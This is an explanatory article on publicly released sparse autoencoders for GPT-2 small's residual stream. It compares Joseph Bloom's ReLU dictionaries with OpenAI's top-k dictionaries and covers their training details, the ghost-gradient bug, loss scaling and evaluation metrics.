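# Open sparse autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small

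## GPT-2 small, its residual stream and sparse autoencoders

GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is among the language models whose internals researchers have studied most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, with a single hidden layer, that researchers train on a model's internal state. That state is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few directions, chosen from tens of thousands that it has learned. Many of these directions respond to something a person can name, such as apologies or Star Wars. Joseph Bloom published a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small in February 2024, OpenAI published another that June, and anyone can download both. How well they serve as a layer-by-layer inventory of what the model represents depends on how the model stores information, what the SAEs learn from it, and what one requires of an inventory.

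### The model and its running sum

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-2 to predict the next word in about eight million web documents, collected from links that Reddit users had posted and upvoted. The smallest has 12 layers, or blocks, and works with vectors of 768 numbers. The paper lists it as having 117 million parameters, which OpenAI later corrected to 124 million. OpenAI announced the models in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but released only a small version at the time because it was concerned that the largest would be misused.

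GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257, and it can take in at most 1,024 of them at once. It starts by looking up two vectors for each token: an embedding for the token itself and another for its position. The position vectors are learned, one for each of the 1,024 slots, rather than computed from a formula. Their sum then goes through the 12 blocks, and each block adds to it twice. First an attention layer brings in information from this and earlier tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately, adds its own result. If the blocks run from 0 to 11 and hₙ is the vector just before block n, then

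h₀ = token embedding + position embedding

hₙ₊₁ = hₙ + (output of attention layer n) + (output of MLP n)

The final vector, h₁₂, is therefore the embeddings plus 24 additions, and the model computes its prediction from it. GPT-2 rescales only a copy of the vector on the way into each layer, so the sum stays exact.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, chose the residual stream for the autoencoders because it holds the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, which might show how the model builds later features from earlier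 ones.

### Why single numbers are hard to read

There is little reason to expect each of the 768 numbers in a residual stream vector to have its own meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave identically with entirely different coordinates (setting aside some details of the rescaling). Individual neurons inside the MLPs are more likely to be meaningful, because the nonlinear function there acts on each neuron separately and so makes each one a special direction. But researchers keep finding that these neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

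One likely cause is that many neurons write to the same few coordinates. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so after eight blocks, 24,576 neurons have written to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks handle this through superposition. A feature is, roughly, a property of the text that the model represents, such as a passage being in French. In superposition, the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction almost at right angles to the others.

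Superposition causes little interference when few features are active, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 (one over the square root of 768). If 50 features are active at strength 1, they add noise of about 0.25 to the reading of any other feature, which a threshold can filter out. If 5,000 were active at once, the noise would be about 2.5, larger than the signal. So superposition works only for sparse features, meaning those absent from most tokens. Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw this pattern in toy networks trained to compress a list of artificial features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. When every feature was always present, the network gave one dimension each to the most important few and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more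 of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network that has enough neurons for all its features, and methods that search for superposed directions can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

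"Toy Models of Superposition" also explains why a complete list of a model's features would matter for safety. To be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive, for example, one would want to make claims about all of its features, not just those somebody has examined. A complete list would allow this, and would also cover dangers nobody had thought to look for. Elhage, Hume and colleagues do not expect anyone to show that a model has no deception feature, since any model that represents the world will represent deception. They hope instead for a result showing that no such feature takes part in certain computations. Superposition makes the features hard to list. If they were at right angles, one could find a direction, remove it and search what was left, but when they overlap, removing one also removes part of the others. The paper suggests either building models without superposition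 or leaving the trained model alone and learning from its activations a set of directions larger than the number of dimensions. SAEs take the second approach.

GPT-2 small is a test case, not a model that anyone worries will deceive them. Bloom picked it because interpretability researchers already knew it well.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in one residual stream vector x and gives back an approximation x̂. The basic version, in notation adapted from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, is

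z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder first subtracts a bias vector, b_dec, which is roughly a typical activation. It then takes the dot product of the result with each encoder direction (a row of W_enc), adds a second bias, and applies the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of the output, z, is the activation of one latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's decoder direction (a column of W_dec), sums the results and adds b_dec back. Each latent therefore has an encoder direction that detects something and a decoder direction that writes something. The full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary, and their number is its width. Bloom's dictionaries have 24,576 latents each, or 32 for every dimension of the stream. Each SAE has about 38 million weights, and the twelve together have more than three times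 as many as GPT-2 small.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latent activations times a constant λ. What one would really like to penalise is L0, the number of latents active on a token, but a count does not change when an activation shifts slightly, so gradient-based training gets no signal from it. The L1 penalty stands in for it, and it has a loophole. Halve every activation and double every decoder direction, and the reconstruction stays the same while the penalty drops by half. The usual fix, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe, is to hold every decoder direction at length 1. OpenAI's dictionaries do without the penalty and keep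 only the k largest activations.

A toy example with two dimensions and three latents shows the arithmetic. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the encoder uses the same three. b_dec is (1, 1), each encoder bias is −0.5, and λ is 1. The example token has x = (4, 2).

- **Encoding.** Subtracting b_dec leaves (3, 1). The dot products are 3, 1 and −2.6, the encoder bias lowers them to 2.5, 0.5 and −3.1, and the ReLU turns the last into 0. Two latents are active, so L0 is 2.
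- **Decoding.** 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (3.5, 1.5).
- **Loss.** The reconstruction is off by 0.5 in each coordinate, for a squared error of 0.5. The penalty is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, and the total is 3.5.

Activations of 3 and 1 would give a perfect reconstruction, but the penalty would be 4, so the slightly inaccurate reconstruction has a lower loss. Gao and colleagues list this shrinking of every active latent towards zero as a drawback of the L1 penalty. Switching the second latent off would be sparser still, but the error would be 1.25 and the penalty 2.5, for a total loss of 3.75.

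Suppose the next token has x = (−0.2, −0.6), which lies along the third direction after b_dec is subtracted. Only the third latent is active, at 1.5, the decoder outputs (0.1, −0.2), and the squared error is 0.25. Average L0 over the two tokens is 1.5. The three directions share two dimensions here without interfering, because the third is never active together with the other two.

### Measuring what survives

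Squared error depends on how large the activations are, so it is hard to compare across layers. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation around their mean that the reconstruction captures, which is 94% for the two toy tokens. It still weights errors in all directions equally, although the model may depend heavily on one direction and hardly at all on another. Researchers therefore also replace x with x̂ in the running model and run the remaining blocks. The loss increase is the resulting rise in the model's average negative log-probability for the actual next token. The KL divergence measures how far the model's whole distribution over the 50,257 possible next tokens has moved, so it also reflects shifts in probability among tokens that did not come next.

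### Latents are not yet features

Many authors, including Bloom, call the latents features, but the two can differ. A latent is part of the SAE and is trained to lower the SAE's loss, whereas a feature belongs to GPT-2. Under the definition Barez and colleagues use, a feature's activation must predict a concept and be causally relevant to it in the model. The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions for their toy models and were not firmly attached to any.

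One of Bloom's examples is a "President" latent at layer 2 that promotes the first names of presidents. Anyone can check that the latent exists and what it responds to. But we need evidence from the model to show that GPT-2 has a president feature, and that the feature is this direction rather than a neighbouring one or a group of several.

### Where the two suites read the stream

An SAE can be attached to the residual stream at thirteen points, h₀ to h₁₂, and the two suites number them differently. Bloom's layer n is the stream before block n (hₙ), while OpenAI's is the stream after it (hₙ₊₁), so Bloom's layer n corresponds to OpenAI's layer n − 1. Gao and colleagues therefore place their layer 8 three quarters of the way through the model, after nine of the twelve blocks.

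| Point in GPT-2 small | Vector | Bloom's layer | OpenAI's layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings, before block 0 | h₀ | 0 | none |
| After block 0 | h₁ | 1 | 0 |
| After block 7 | h₈ | 8 | 7 |
| After block 8 | h₉ | 9 | 8 |
| After block 10 | h₁₁ | 11 | 10 |
| After block 11 | h₁₂ | none | 11 |

The offset is easy to overlook. When a reader could not reproduce some of the published figures, Bloom re-ran the evaluation and then wondered whether the reader had taken activations from the wrong point, though the cause turned out to be something else. The offset matters most at the ends of the network. Bloom's layer 0 contains only the embeddings, before attention has moved any information between tokens, so its latents can detect only a token's identity and its position in the text. Comparing "layer 0" across the two suites would mean comparing those latents with OpenAI's, which read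 the stream after a full block of attention and MLP.

### What an inventory would need

Leask and colleagues call a dictionary canonical if it is a proper list of a model's basic units. It must be complete, with an entry for every feature the model has. It must be unique, because if training a second dictionary on the same model gave a different list, some entries would result from the training run rather than the model. Its entries must also be indivisible. If the model represents "blue" and "square" separately and the dictionary has one entry for "blue square", the dictionary lists a combination and may lack entries for the parts.

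The training loss rewards close reconstruction from few active latents. It has no term for completeness, uniqueness or indivisibility, so these could arise only as by-products. On uniqueness, Barez and colleagues note that classical dictionary learning can recover the true directions when they overlap little, but that the overlap in large language models is probably too great for the guarantee to hold. Leask and colleagues, whose experiments include dictionaries for GPT-2 small, doubt that any single dictionary width meets all three requirements.

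## The community ReLU dictionaries for all twelve layers

Bloom released the twelve SAEs on February 2, 2024, and announced them in an informal post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom was then in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, with Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors. All twelve SAEs have the same width and training settings, which makes layers easy to compare if the settings have the same effect at every layer. Bloom and the post's readers came to different conclusions about whether this is true of one setting, the L1 coefficient.

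| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Latents per dictionary | 24,576 |
| Training text | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's own training set |
| Context length | 128 tokens |
| Batch size | 4,096 tokens, for about 73,000 training steps |
| L1 coefficient (λ) | 0.00008 |
| Learning rate | 0.0004, after a warmup of 5,000 steps |
| Training time | about 3 hours per dictionary |

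The batch size and warmup length come from Bloom's public training log, *Jbloom's workspace*, which covers a layer 8 run with the same recipe.

A week earlier, Bloom had trained a dictionary of about 50,000 latents in 20 hours on a billion tokens, at a cost of perhaps $10. At that hourly price, the whole new suite cost about $20. Most of the saving came from using fewer tokens. The log shows that training on 300 million tokens took 4 hours 23 minutes for a dictionary of 49,152 latents and 3 hours 16 minutes for one of 24,576, so halving the width saved only about an hour. Bloom cut the number of tokens after giving up resampling, an older remedy for dead latents that gives them fresh weights several times during training. The loss jumps each time, and training has to continue until it settles.

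### The buffer, the warmup and the starting bias

GPT-2 small processes the text in passages of 128 tokens, and activations from the same passage tend to be related. A batch of 4,096 taken in order would come from only 32 passages. Bloom therefore kept a buffer of about 500,000 activation vectors and drew batches from it at random. The code of SAELens, the library that grew out of Bloom's training code, shows how this works. With the sizes from the log, the steps are:

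1. Run GPT-2 small on 2,048 passages and store the 262,144 vectors from the chosen layer.
2. Run it on another 2,048 passages, add their vectors, and shuffle all 524,288.
3. Set half of them aside and train on the other half, in 64 batches of 4,096.
4. Replace the used half with vectors from new passages, shuffle again, and return to step 3.

A batch then usually has only a token or two from any one passage. Bloom trained on each vector once and didn't use all of OpenWebText, so overfitting was not much of a concern. But because the passages were short, the SAEs trained only on the first 128 positions, and they reconstruct activations much less well further into a text.

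Learning-rate warmup is meant to keep latents from dying early in training. If a large update moves a latent's encoder direction or bias so far that no token activates it, the ReLU passes back no gradient and the latent stays off. Warmup keeps the first updates small by raising the learning rate to its full value over 5,000 steps, about 7% of training. Conmy had found that this saved latents from dying. Bloom also saw a fairly large difference from warmup before adopting ghost gradients, but did not test the two methods separately.

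The decoder bias b_dec starts at the geometric median of a sample of activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The mean minimises the total squared distance instead, so outliers shift it more. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, the geometric median is 3 and the mean is 20. If b_dec starts far from the centre of the data, some latents may end up active on nearly every token to make up the difference. Bloom reports that the median seemed to help avoid these dense latents, which had made the statistics of earlier runs look deceptively good. Bloom thought the mean might work just as well, although in some of the SAEs the trained b_dec ended up closer to the median.

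### Ghost gradients and the bug

Ghost gradients are a way to revive latents that have died anyway. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had introduced them in January, only weeks before Bloom's release. They work by pointing the dead latents at whatever the living ones fail to reconstruct. An undated explainer, *A note on ghost grads*, sets out the method, and the SAELens code fills in the scaling:

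1. Run the SAE as usual and compute its error, x − x̂.
2. Pick out the dead latents. Bloom counted a latent as dead after 5,000 steps without activating, or about 20 million tokens.
3. Compute their activations again with an exponential in place of the ReLU. The exponential is positive everywhere and so is its slope, so every dead latent now gets a gradient.
4. Multiply these activations by the dead latents' decoder directions, add up the results, and scale the sum to half the length of the error.
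5. Add the squared distance between this sum and the error to the training loss, rescaled to match the ordinary reconstruction loss.

In symbols, with only the dead latents taking part and γ as the scaling factor from step 4, the extra term before its final rescaling is

L_ghost = ‖γ W_dec exp(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc) − (x − x̂)‖²

The sum leaves out b_dec because x̂ already includes it. *A note on ghost grads* warns that a couple of independent implementations had added it by mistake.

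Bloom's code had a different mistake, which a reader pointed out the day after the release. It applied the ReLU and then took the exponential of the result. For a dead latent whose input to the activation function is −2, the correct version gives exp(−2), about 0.14, and the slope is also 0.14, so the encoder gets a gradient. In Bloom's version, the ReLU turns −2 into 0, the exponential turns 0 into 1, and the slope is zero. Every dead latent therefore had an activation of exactly 1 on every token. The extra loss was meant to change what the latent's encoder detected, but it could only change the decoder direction.

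Bloom had credited ghost gradients with the low number of dead latents, and wrote that the error made the results surprising. Ablation runs then suggested that a reduction in width explained the later layers, where almost every latent is alive. Bloom had cut the width from about 50,000 latents to 24,576 after seeming to get ghost gradients working, and a narrower dictionary has fewer dead latents anyway. A correct implementation of ghost gradients reduced dead latents further, though the post gives no figures. Bloom still judged the released dictionaries to be quite good.

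So the suite's low count of dead latents is not evidence that ghost gradients work. The training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, also mentions very strange oscillations in the training curves when ghost gradients were on, though these did not appear to affect quality. The method did not remain standard practice for long. By mid-2024, SAELens had the corrected formula but left ghost gradients off by default. In a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's team used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because less than 1% of their latents were dead at the end of training.

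### Results by layer

The loss column below is for one SAE at a time. Without an SAE, GPT-2 small's loss is about 3.3.

| Bloom's layer | Variance explained | L0 | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.2 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.7 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.8 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.8 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.1 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 43.6 | 3.45 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.7 | 3.44 |
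| 7 | 93.08% | 57.3 | 3.45 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.5 | 3.45 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.1 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.8 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.2 | 3.57 |

The post's summary gives an L0 of 5 for the first layer, which does not match its table. Small differences in the loss column may mean little. When challenged on these numbers, Bloom suspected that they came from one very small batch at the end of training, which might be why layer 3 looks worse than layers 4 to 9. The code also inflated variance explained by not subtracting the mean when it measured the total variation, but Bloom corrected this for layers 1 and 7 and got very similar results.

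Layer 0 is unusual because the stream there holds only the token and position embeddings. A dictionary with a latent for each of the 50,257 tokens and each of the 128 positions could reconstruct every vector perfectly with two active latents. Bloom's dictionary has fewer than half as many latents as there are tokens, and uses 12 at a time. Some of these latents may represent properties that many tokens share, which could be more informative than a list of tokens. But even here, L0 does not measure how many things the model has put into the stream.

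### Does the L1 penalty press equally hard at every layer?

Residual stream vectors get longer with depth. If the vectors at a late layer were ten times as long as those at an early one and otherwise identical, the latent activations would also have to be ten times as large, because the decoder vectors cannot grow longer. The L1 term would then grow tenfold. Whether the penalty becomes stronger or weaker relative to the reconstruction error depends on how the code scales that error.

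| Error term in the loss | Growth of error term | Growth of L1 term | Pressure towards sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 100 times | 10 times | 10 times weaker |
| Squared error divided by the vector's squared length | none | 10 times | 10 times stronger |
| Squared error divided by the vector's length | 10 times | 10 times | unchanged |

("Length" here means distance from the mean activation.)

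The first view is the one in the post. Georg Lang had pointed out to Bloom that the squared error grows quadratically with vector length and the L1 term only linearly, so training pushes less hard for sparsity in later layers. Bloom thought this would explain the rise in L0. The reader who had failed to reproduce some of the figures took the second view, because they understood the code to divide the squared error by the variance. That reader suggested using the plain error instead of its square, so that both terms would grow at the same rate.

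A third commenter quoted the actual line of code and asked why it contained a square root. Nobody answered, but the square root settles the matter. The line adds up the squares of a vector's 768 coordinates, after subtracting the mean, and then takes the root. That is the vector's length, not its squared length, so the third row of the table applies. SAELens has the same formula as an option called "dense_batch". (Some of Bloom's later runs in *Jbloom's workspace* have a normalisation setting called "variance", possibly a loose name for the same thing.)

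The numbers in the layer 8 log fit this reading. The logged error term is 0.0113. The latent activations sum to 143.2 on average, which gives an L1 term of 0.0115 after multiplying by λ, and the two terms add up to the logged total of 0.0228. The code averaged the squared error over the 768 coordinates, and the released layer 8 dictionary leaves about 7.4% of the variation unexplained. We can use these figures to test each row:

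- **Plain squared error.** An error term of 0.0113 would mean that the vectors were only about 11 units long. That is too short for 65 active latents whose activations sum to 143, unless many of them cancel out.
- **Division by squared length.** The error term would be 0.074 divided by 768, or about 0.0001. If the code averaged the squared length over the coordinates too, it would be 0.074. Neither is close to 0.0113.
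- **Division by length.** The vectors would be about 117 units long, which is compatible with activations that sum to 143.

With N for the length of a token's vector, that token's loss is then proportional to

(‖x − x̂‖ / N)² + 0.061 × ‖z‖₁ / N

where 0.061 is 768 × 0.00008. Both parts are ratios, so making all the vectors longer does not change the balance between them. Longer vectors alone therefore do not explain why L0 climbs from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. The table of results points the same way. A weaker penalty would have bought better reconstruction with the extra latents, but the unexplained variation grows from under 1% to 8% over the same layers. Bloom noticed this and called it interesting. Later activations seem to be harder to describe with 24,576 latents.

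Even under equal sparsity pressure, L0 does not measure how much the model represents at each layer. It also depends on the SAE's width, and the same width may be more than an early layer needs but too small for a late one. About a fifth of the latents in the first three layers are dead, whereas nearly all are alive from layer 5 on, and Bloom's training report suggests training larger SAEs for the later layers. Comparing L0 between layers also requires taking reconstruction quality into account. Layer 11 has a lower L0 and a higher variance explained than layer 9, so its activations are easier to compress by both measures. Layer 10 has a lower L0 than layer 9 but a worse reconstruction, so ranking those two would require training SAEs on each at several values of λ.

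The right value of λ depends on the error formula. By default, the mid-2024 version of SAELens sums the squared error over the coordinates without dividing it by anything. With that formula, λ would have to be about 7 instead of 0.00008 to keep the same balance between error and sparsity at layer 8. To remove this dependence on scale, Anthropic's later recipe rescales the activations so that one value of λ has the same effect in models of different sizes, and *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a normalisation to make the loss consistent across layers.

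### Other ReLU dictionaries, and how to load Bloom's

A set of SAEs older than Bloom's is available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It covers both the residual stream and the MLP outputs of GPT-2 small, and each SAE was trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText with Nanda's open-source code. Later in 2024 came SAEs trained end to end, meaning that the training loss depends on how the reconstruction affects the model's output. The logs in *GPT2 Learning functionally important features with end-to-end dictionary learning* compare these with "local" SAEs, which, like Bloom's, learn only to reconstruct activations. The logs include SAEs at points before blocks 2 and 6, which can be compared with Bloom's SAEs for layers 2 and 6.

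Bloom's original files needed the original code, which the post itself called "pretty crazy". A second upload, *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, removed that obstacle. It has a folder for each layer with the settings, 151 megabytes of weights, and a small file that records how often each latent activates. SAELens, by Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, downloads a layer with one command:

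`SAE.from_pretrained(release="gpt2-small-res-jb", sae_id="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre")`

The "res-jb" stands for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom", a label Neuronpedia's developer made up when adding the suite to the site. The "resid_pre" at the end of the second name means the residual stream before the block. The SAELens documentation still used this suite as its loading example in 2025. By 2026 the library was at version 6 and its example was an SAE for Google's larger Gemma 2 model, but the Hugging Face page still had instructions for loading Bloom's SAEs, and visitors could still search the layer 6 dictionary on Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* page. Older instructions are written for a loading command that returns three results (the SAE, its settings and the activation frequencies), while the version 6 example is written for one that returns only the SAE.

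Once loaded, the SAE is a PyTorch module with `encode` and `decode` functions. The vectors to encode can come from TransformerLens, a model-inspection library that SAELens builds on, or from Hugging Face's own software. SAELens can also insert the SAE into the running model. One option adds the reconstruction error back to the SAE's output, so that the model behaves normally until the researcher changes a latent. The researcher can then test one latent's effect without also disturbing what the SAE fails to capture.

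It is less clear whether Bloom also released a thirteenth dictionary, for the stream after the last block. The post and the original model card, *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, both describe twelve, and the post's table covers only the points before each block. The curves in the training report come from a set of 13 runs. The extra run could have trained an SAE on the final stream or repeated another layer. OpenAI's suite does have a dictionary at that point, and *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* makes it available through SAELens as "blocks.11.hook_resid_post".

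## OpenAI's top-k dictionaries

OpenAI published its dictionaries for GPT-2 small in June 2024 with the first version of the paper by Gao and colleagues, and a conference version followed at ICLR 2025. The encoder keeps only the k highest-scoring latents on each token, so training needs no L1 penalty and the researcher chooses L0 directly. Bloom could control L0 only indirectly, through λ, and it ranged from 12 to 71 across layers.

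### What OpenAI released

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 96 dictionaries in the release. There are two at each of four points in each of the twelve blocks, one with 32,768 latents and one with 131,072.

| Point in block n | Vector | Name in the configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention output | what attention layer n adds | hook_attn_out |
| Stream after attention | hₙ + attention output | hook_resid_mid |
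| MLP output | what MLP n adds | hook_mlp_out |
| Stream after the block | hₙ₊₁ | hook_resid_post |

Half of the dictionaries are trained on the residual stream, 24 in the middle of a block and 24 at the end. Those at the end of a block correspond to Bloom's.

Neuronpedia lists the narrower dictionary for the stream after block 8 as `v5_32k_layer_8.pt`, with a width of 32,768, a context size of 64 tokens and the activation function "topk". Its page *gpt2-small · 0-res_post_128k-oai* gives the same context size and activation function for a layer 0 dictionary with 131,072 latents, named `v5_128k_layer_0`. Both `v5` names come from Bloom's reformatted copies. Both pages give the architecture as "standard", which may be why *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* wrongly describes the whole family as ReLU SAEs.

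Neither configuration page gives k. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) uses the 32,768-latent dictionary for layer 8 as a baseline and lists its k as 32. The wider dictionaries probably have the same k, since Gao and colleagues describe an experiment on a GPT-2 small dictionary with 131,072 latents and k = 32. If k is 32 for both widths, the average latent is active on at most one token in 1,024 in the narrower dictionaries and one in 4,096 in the wider ones.

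OpenAI had released an earlier set of dictionaries in December 2023, which Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* lists under "MLP Post". Their inputs are the activations of the neurons inside each MLP, not the residual stream.

Gao and colleagues study only layer 8 in depth, although the 2024 release covers every block. They wanted a layer near the end of the network, where they expected many features, but wanted to avoid layers specialised for predicting the next token. Their early dictionaries for the last layer also looked worse than those for layer 8. Other layers appear only in an appendix, so most of the results below are evidence only about layer 8.

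### The top-k rule

Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed autoencoders of this kind in 2013. OpenAI's have the same decoder as the ReLU version, but the encoder and the loss are

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The encoder has no bias term. Gao and colleagues found that adding one made training converge slightly faster but did not change the final error.

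The toy dictionary from the first section shows the difference. Its decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), the encoder uses the same three directions, and b_dec is (1, 1). For the token x = (4, 2), the three scores are 3, 1 and −2.6.

- **k = 2.** The encoder keeps 3 and 1, and the reconstruction is (4, 2), which is exact. With the L1 penalty it was (3.5, 1.5).
- **k = 1.** The encoder keeps only 3. The reconstruction is (4, 1), with a squared error of 1.

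For the other toy token, (−0.2, −0.6), the scores are −1.2, −1.6 and 2. If k is 2, the two largest are 2 and −1.2, and keeping the negative one would move the first coordinate of the reconstruction from −0.2 to −1.4. OpenAI's code prevents this by also applying a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. Gao and colleagues report that the ReLU makes no visible difference to their training curves, because the k largest scores are almost always positive for reasonable values of k. But *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in top-k SAEs trained on GPT-2 with k as high as 128, the kth score was often negative as k grew. So k is the maximum number of scores kept, and when k is 32 the actual number is probably close to 32.

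Dropping the penalty also removes the need to choose λ. OpenAI still rescales every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step. Top-k doesn't need this, since there is no penalty to get around, but Gao and colleagues kept it because it slightly improved reconstruction.

### Testing for shrinkage

Gao and colleagues tested how much of the difference between ReLU and top-k SAEs is explained by the L1 penalty shrinking activations. They ran a trained encoder and recorded which latents were active. Then they held that selection and the decoder fixed and searched for the positive activation values that minimized reconstruction error. In the toy example with the L1 penalty, this refinement would raise the activations from 2.5 and 0.5 to 3 and 1.

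Refinement raised the activations of the ReLU SAEs on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. For the top-k SAEs, the changes were smaller and went up about as often as down. Both kinds reconstructed better after refinement, so top-k encoders do not find the best values either.

The ReLU SAEs improved when their activations were refined, but they were still worse than the top-k SAEs. The refined values were the best possible for the given latents and directions, so the remaining difference must come from the directions the SAEs learned or from which latents they selected.

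### Input normalisation and short contexts

OpenAI trained its dictionaries on rescaled vectors, like the inputs to GPT-2's layers. Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean of each vector's 768 coordinates from every coordinate, then divided the vector by its length, so every input had length 1.

Normalisation matters most for the first token of a text. At most layers, its vector is more than ten times as long as those at other positions. Without normalisation, its squared error would dominate the loss, so training would focus heavily on that position.

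The dictionary gets no information about a vector's original length, so to put a reconstruction back into the model, one must multiply it by that length and add the mean back. OpenAI's error figures are also not directly comparable with Bloom's, because OpenAI measures error on vectors of equal length and Bloom measured it on the original ones. The paper reports normalised mean squared error, which is the SAE's error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. This equals one minus the variance explained, so an error of 0.1 corresponds to 90% of variance explained.

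The training texts were 64 tokens long, half the length of Bloom's. Neuronpedia builds its dashboards for these dictionaries from 128-token prompts, so half of the tokens used for each dashboard are at positions the dictionary was not trained on.

### Keeping latents alive

Under top-k, a latent can have a positive score on many tokens and still be dead, because it never ranks among the top 32. It then has no effect on the reconstruction and gets no gradient. In a test dictionary for GPT-2 small with about two million latents, up to 90% of them died when Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures. Two changes to the training were mainly responsible for preventing this.

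The first is tied initialisation. Each latent starts with a random decoder direction and a parallel encoder direction, so it initially detects the same direction that it writes. Training can then move the two apart. Tied initialisation also improved reconstruction substantially in a dictionary of 131,072 latents.

The second is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which resembles ghost gradients in having dead latents reconstruct what the living ones leave over. Its steps are:

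1. Flag a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens.
2. Run the SAE as usual and compute its error, e = x − x̂.
3. Rank the dead latents by their scores on this token and keep the top 512.
4. Multiply their activations by their decoder directions and add up the results to get ê, an estimate of the error.
5. Add the squared distance between e and ê to the loss, with a small weight α.

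The full loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², with α = 1/32

The code also normalises the second term for each token, because the size of the error changes during training. 512 is a power of two near half of the stream's 768 dimensions. Gao and colleagues found that training was not very sensitive to this value or to α.

AuxK doesn't need the exponential that ghost gradients use, because a latent that ranks too low to be selected among all 32,768 can still rank high among the dead ones. It adds only about 10% to training compute because it reuses the encoder's scores. Gao and colleagues report that it leaves almost no dead latents by the end of training. Later work has kept the method with small changes. For example, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data, reduces the weight of the term when only a few latents are dead.

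### Comparison with ReLU, Gated and ProLU

Gao and colleagues compared top-k with the Gated SAE, ProLU, and the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The Gated SAE decides whether a latent is active separately from how strongly, so the penalty need not shrink the activations. ProLU sets any score below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Comparison | Result |
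| --- | --- |
| Reconstruction at equal L0, 32,768 latents | top-k better than ReLU and ProLU, about equal to Gated |
| Improvement with width at L0 = 128 | steeper for top-k than for ReLU |
| Loss increase at equal L0, 131,072 latents | lowest for top-k |
| Loss increase at equal reconstruction error, L0 = 128 | lowest for top-k |

The last row shows that top-k's advantage is larger in the model's predictions than in squared error. The errors that remain seem to affect GPT-2's predictions less.

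The comparison was reasonably fair to the ReLU SAEs used as baselines. Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates and five penalty strengths for them, and trained them for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. The baselines also had few dead latents, so dead latents do not explain their worse results. But OpenAI trained these baselines itself, and they differ from Bloom's SAEs in width, amount of training text and input normalisation. The results therefore support top-k as a method, but do not by themselves show which of the two published suites is better.

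The June 2024 version of the paper also reports a result somewhat in favour of ReLU training. Gao and colleagues found that training ReLU SAEs with a weak penalty and applying top-k only afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0. Some of the flaws in a sparse ReLU dictionary can therefore come from the strong penalty during training.

Noroozi and colleagues trained a top-k variant that did better than OpenAI's dictionary on SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, but only marginally better on a second benchmark with 113 datasets. They trained it at the same point after block 8, with the same width and k. The variant first applies a learned linear transformation to the activations. Each latent then uses one direction of length 1 for both detecting and writing, so it cannot get into the top k just because its encoder weights or bias are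 large.

### How the results scale on GPT-2 small

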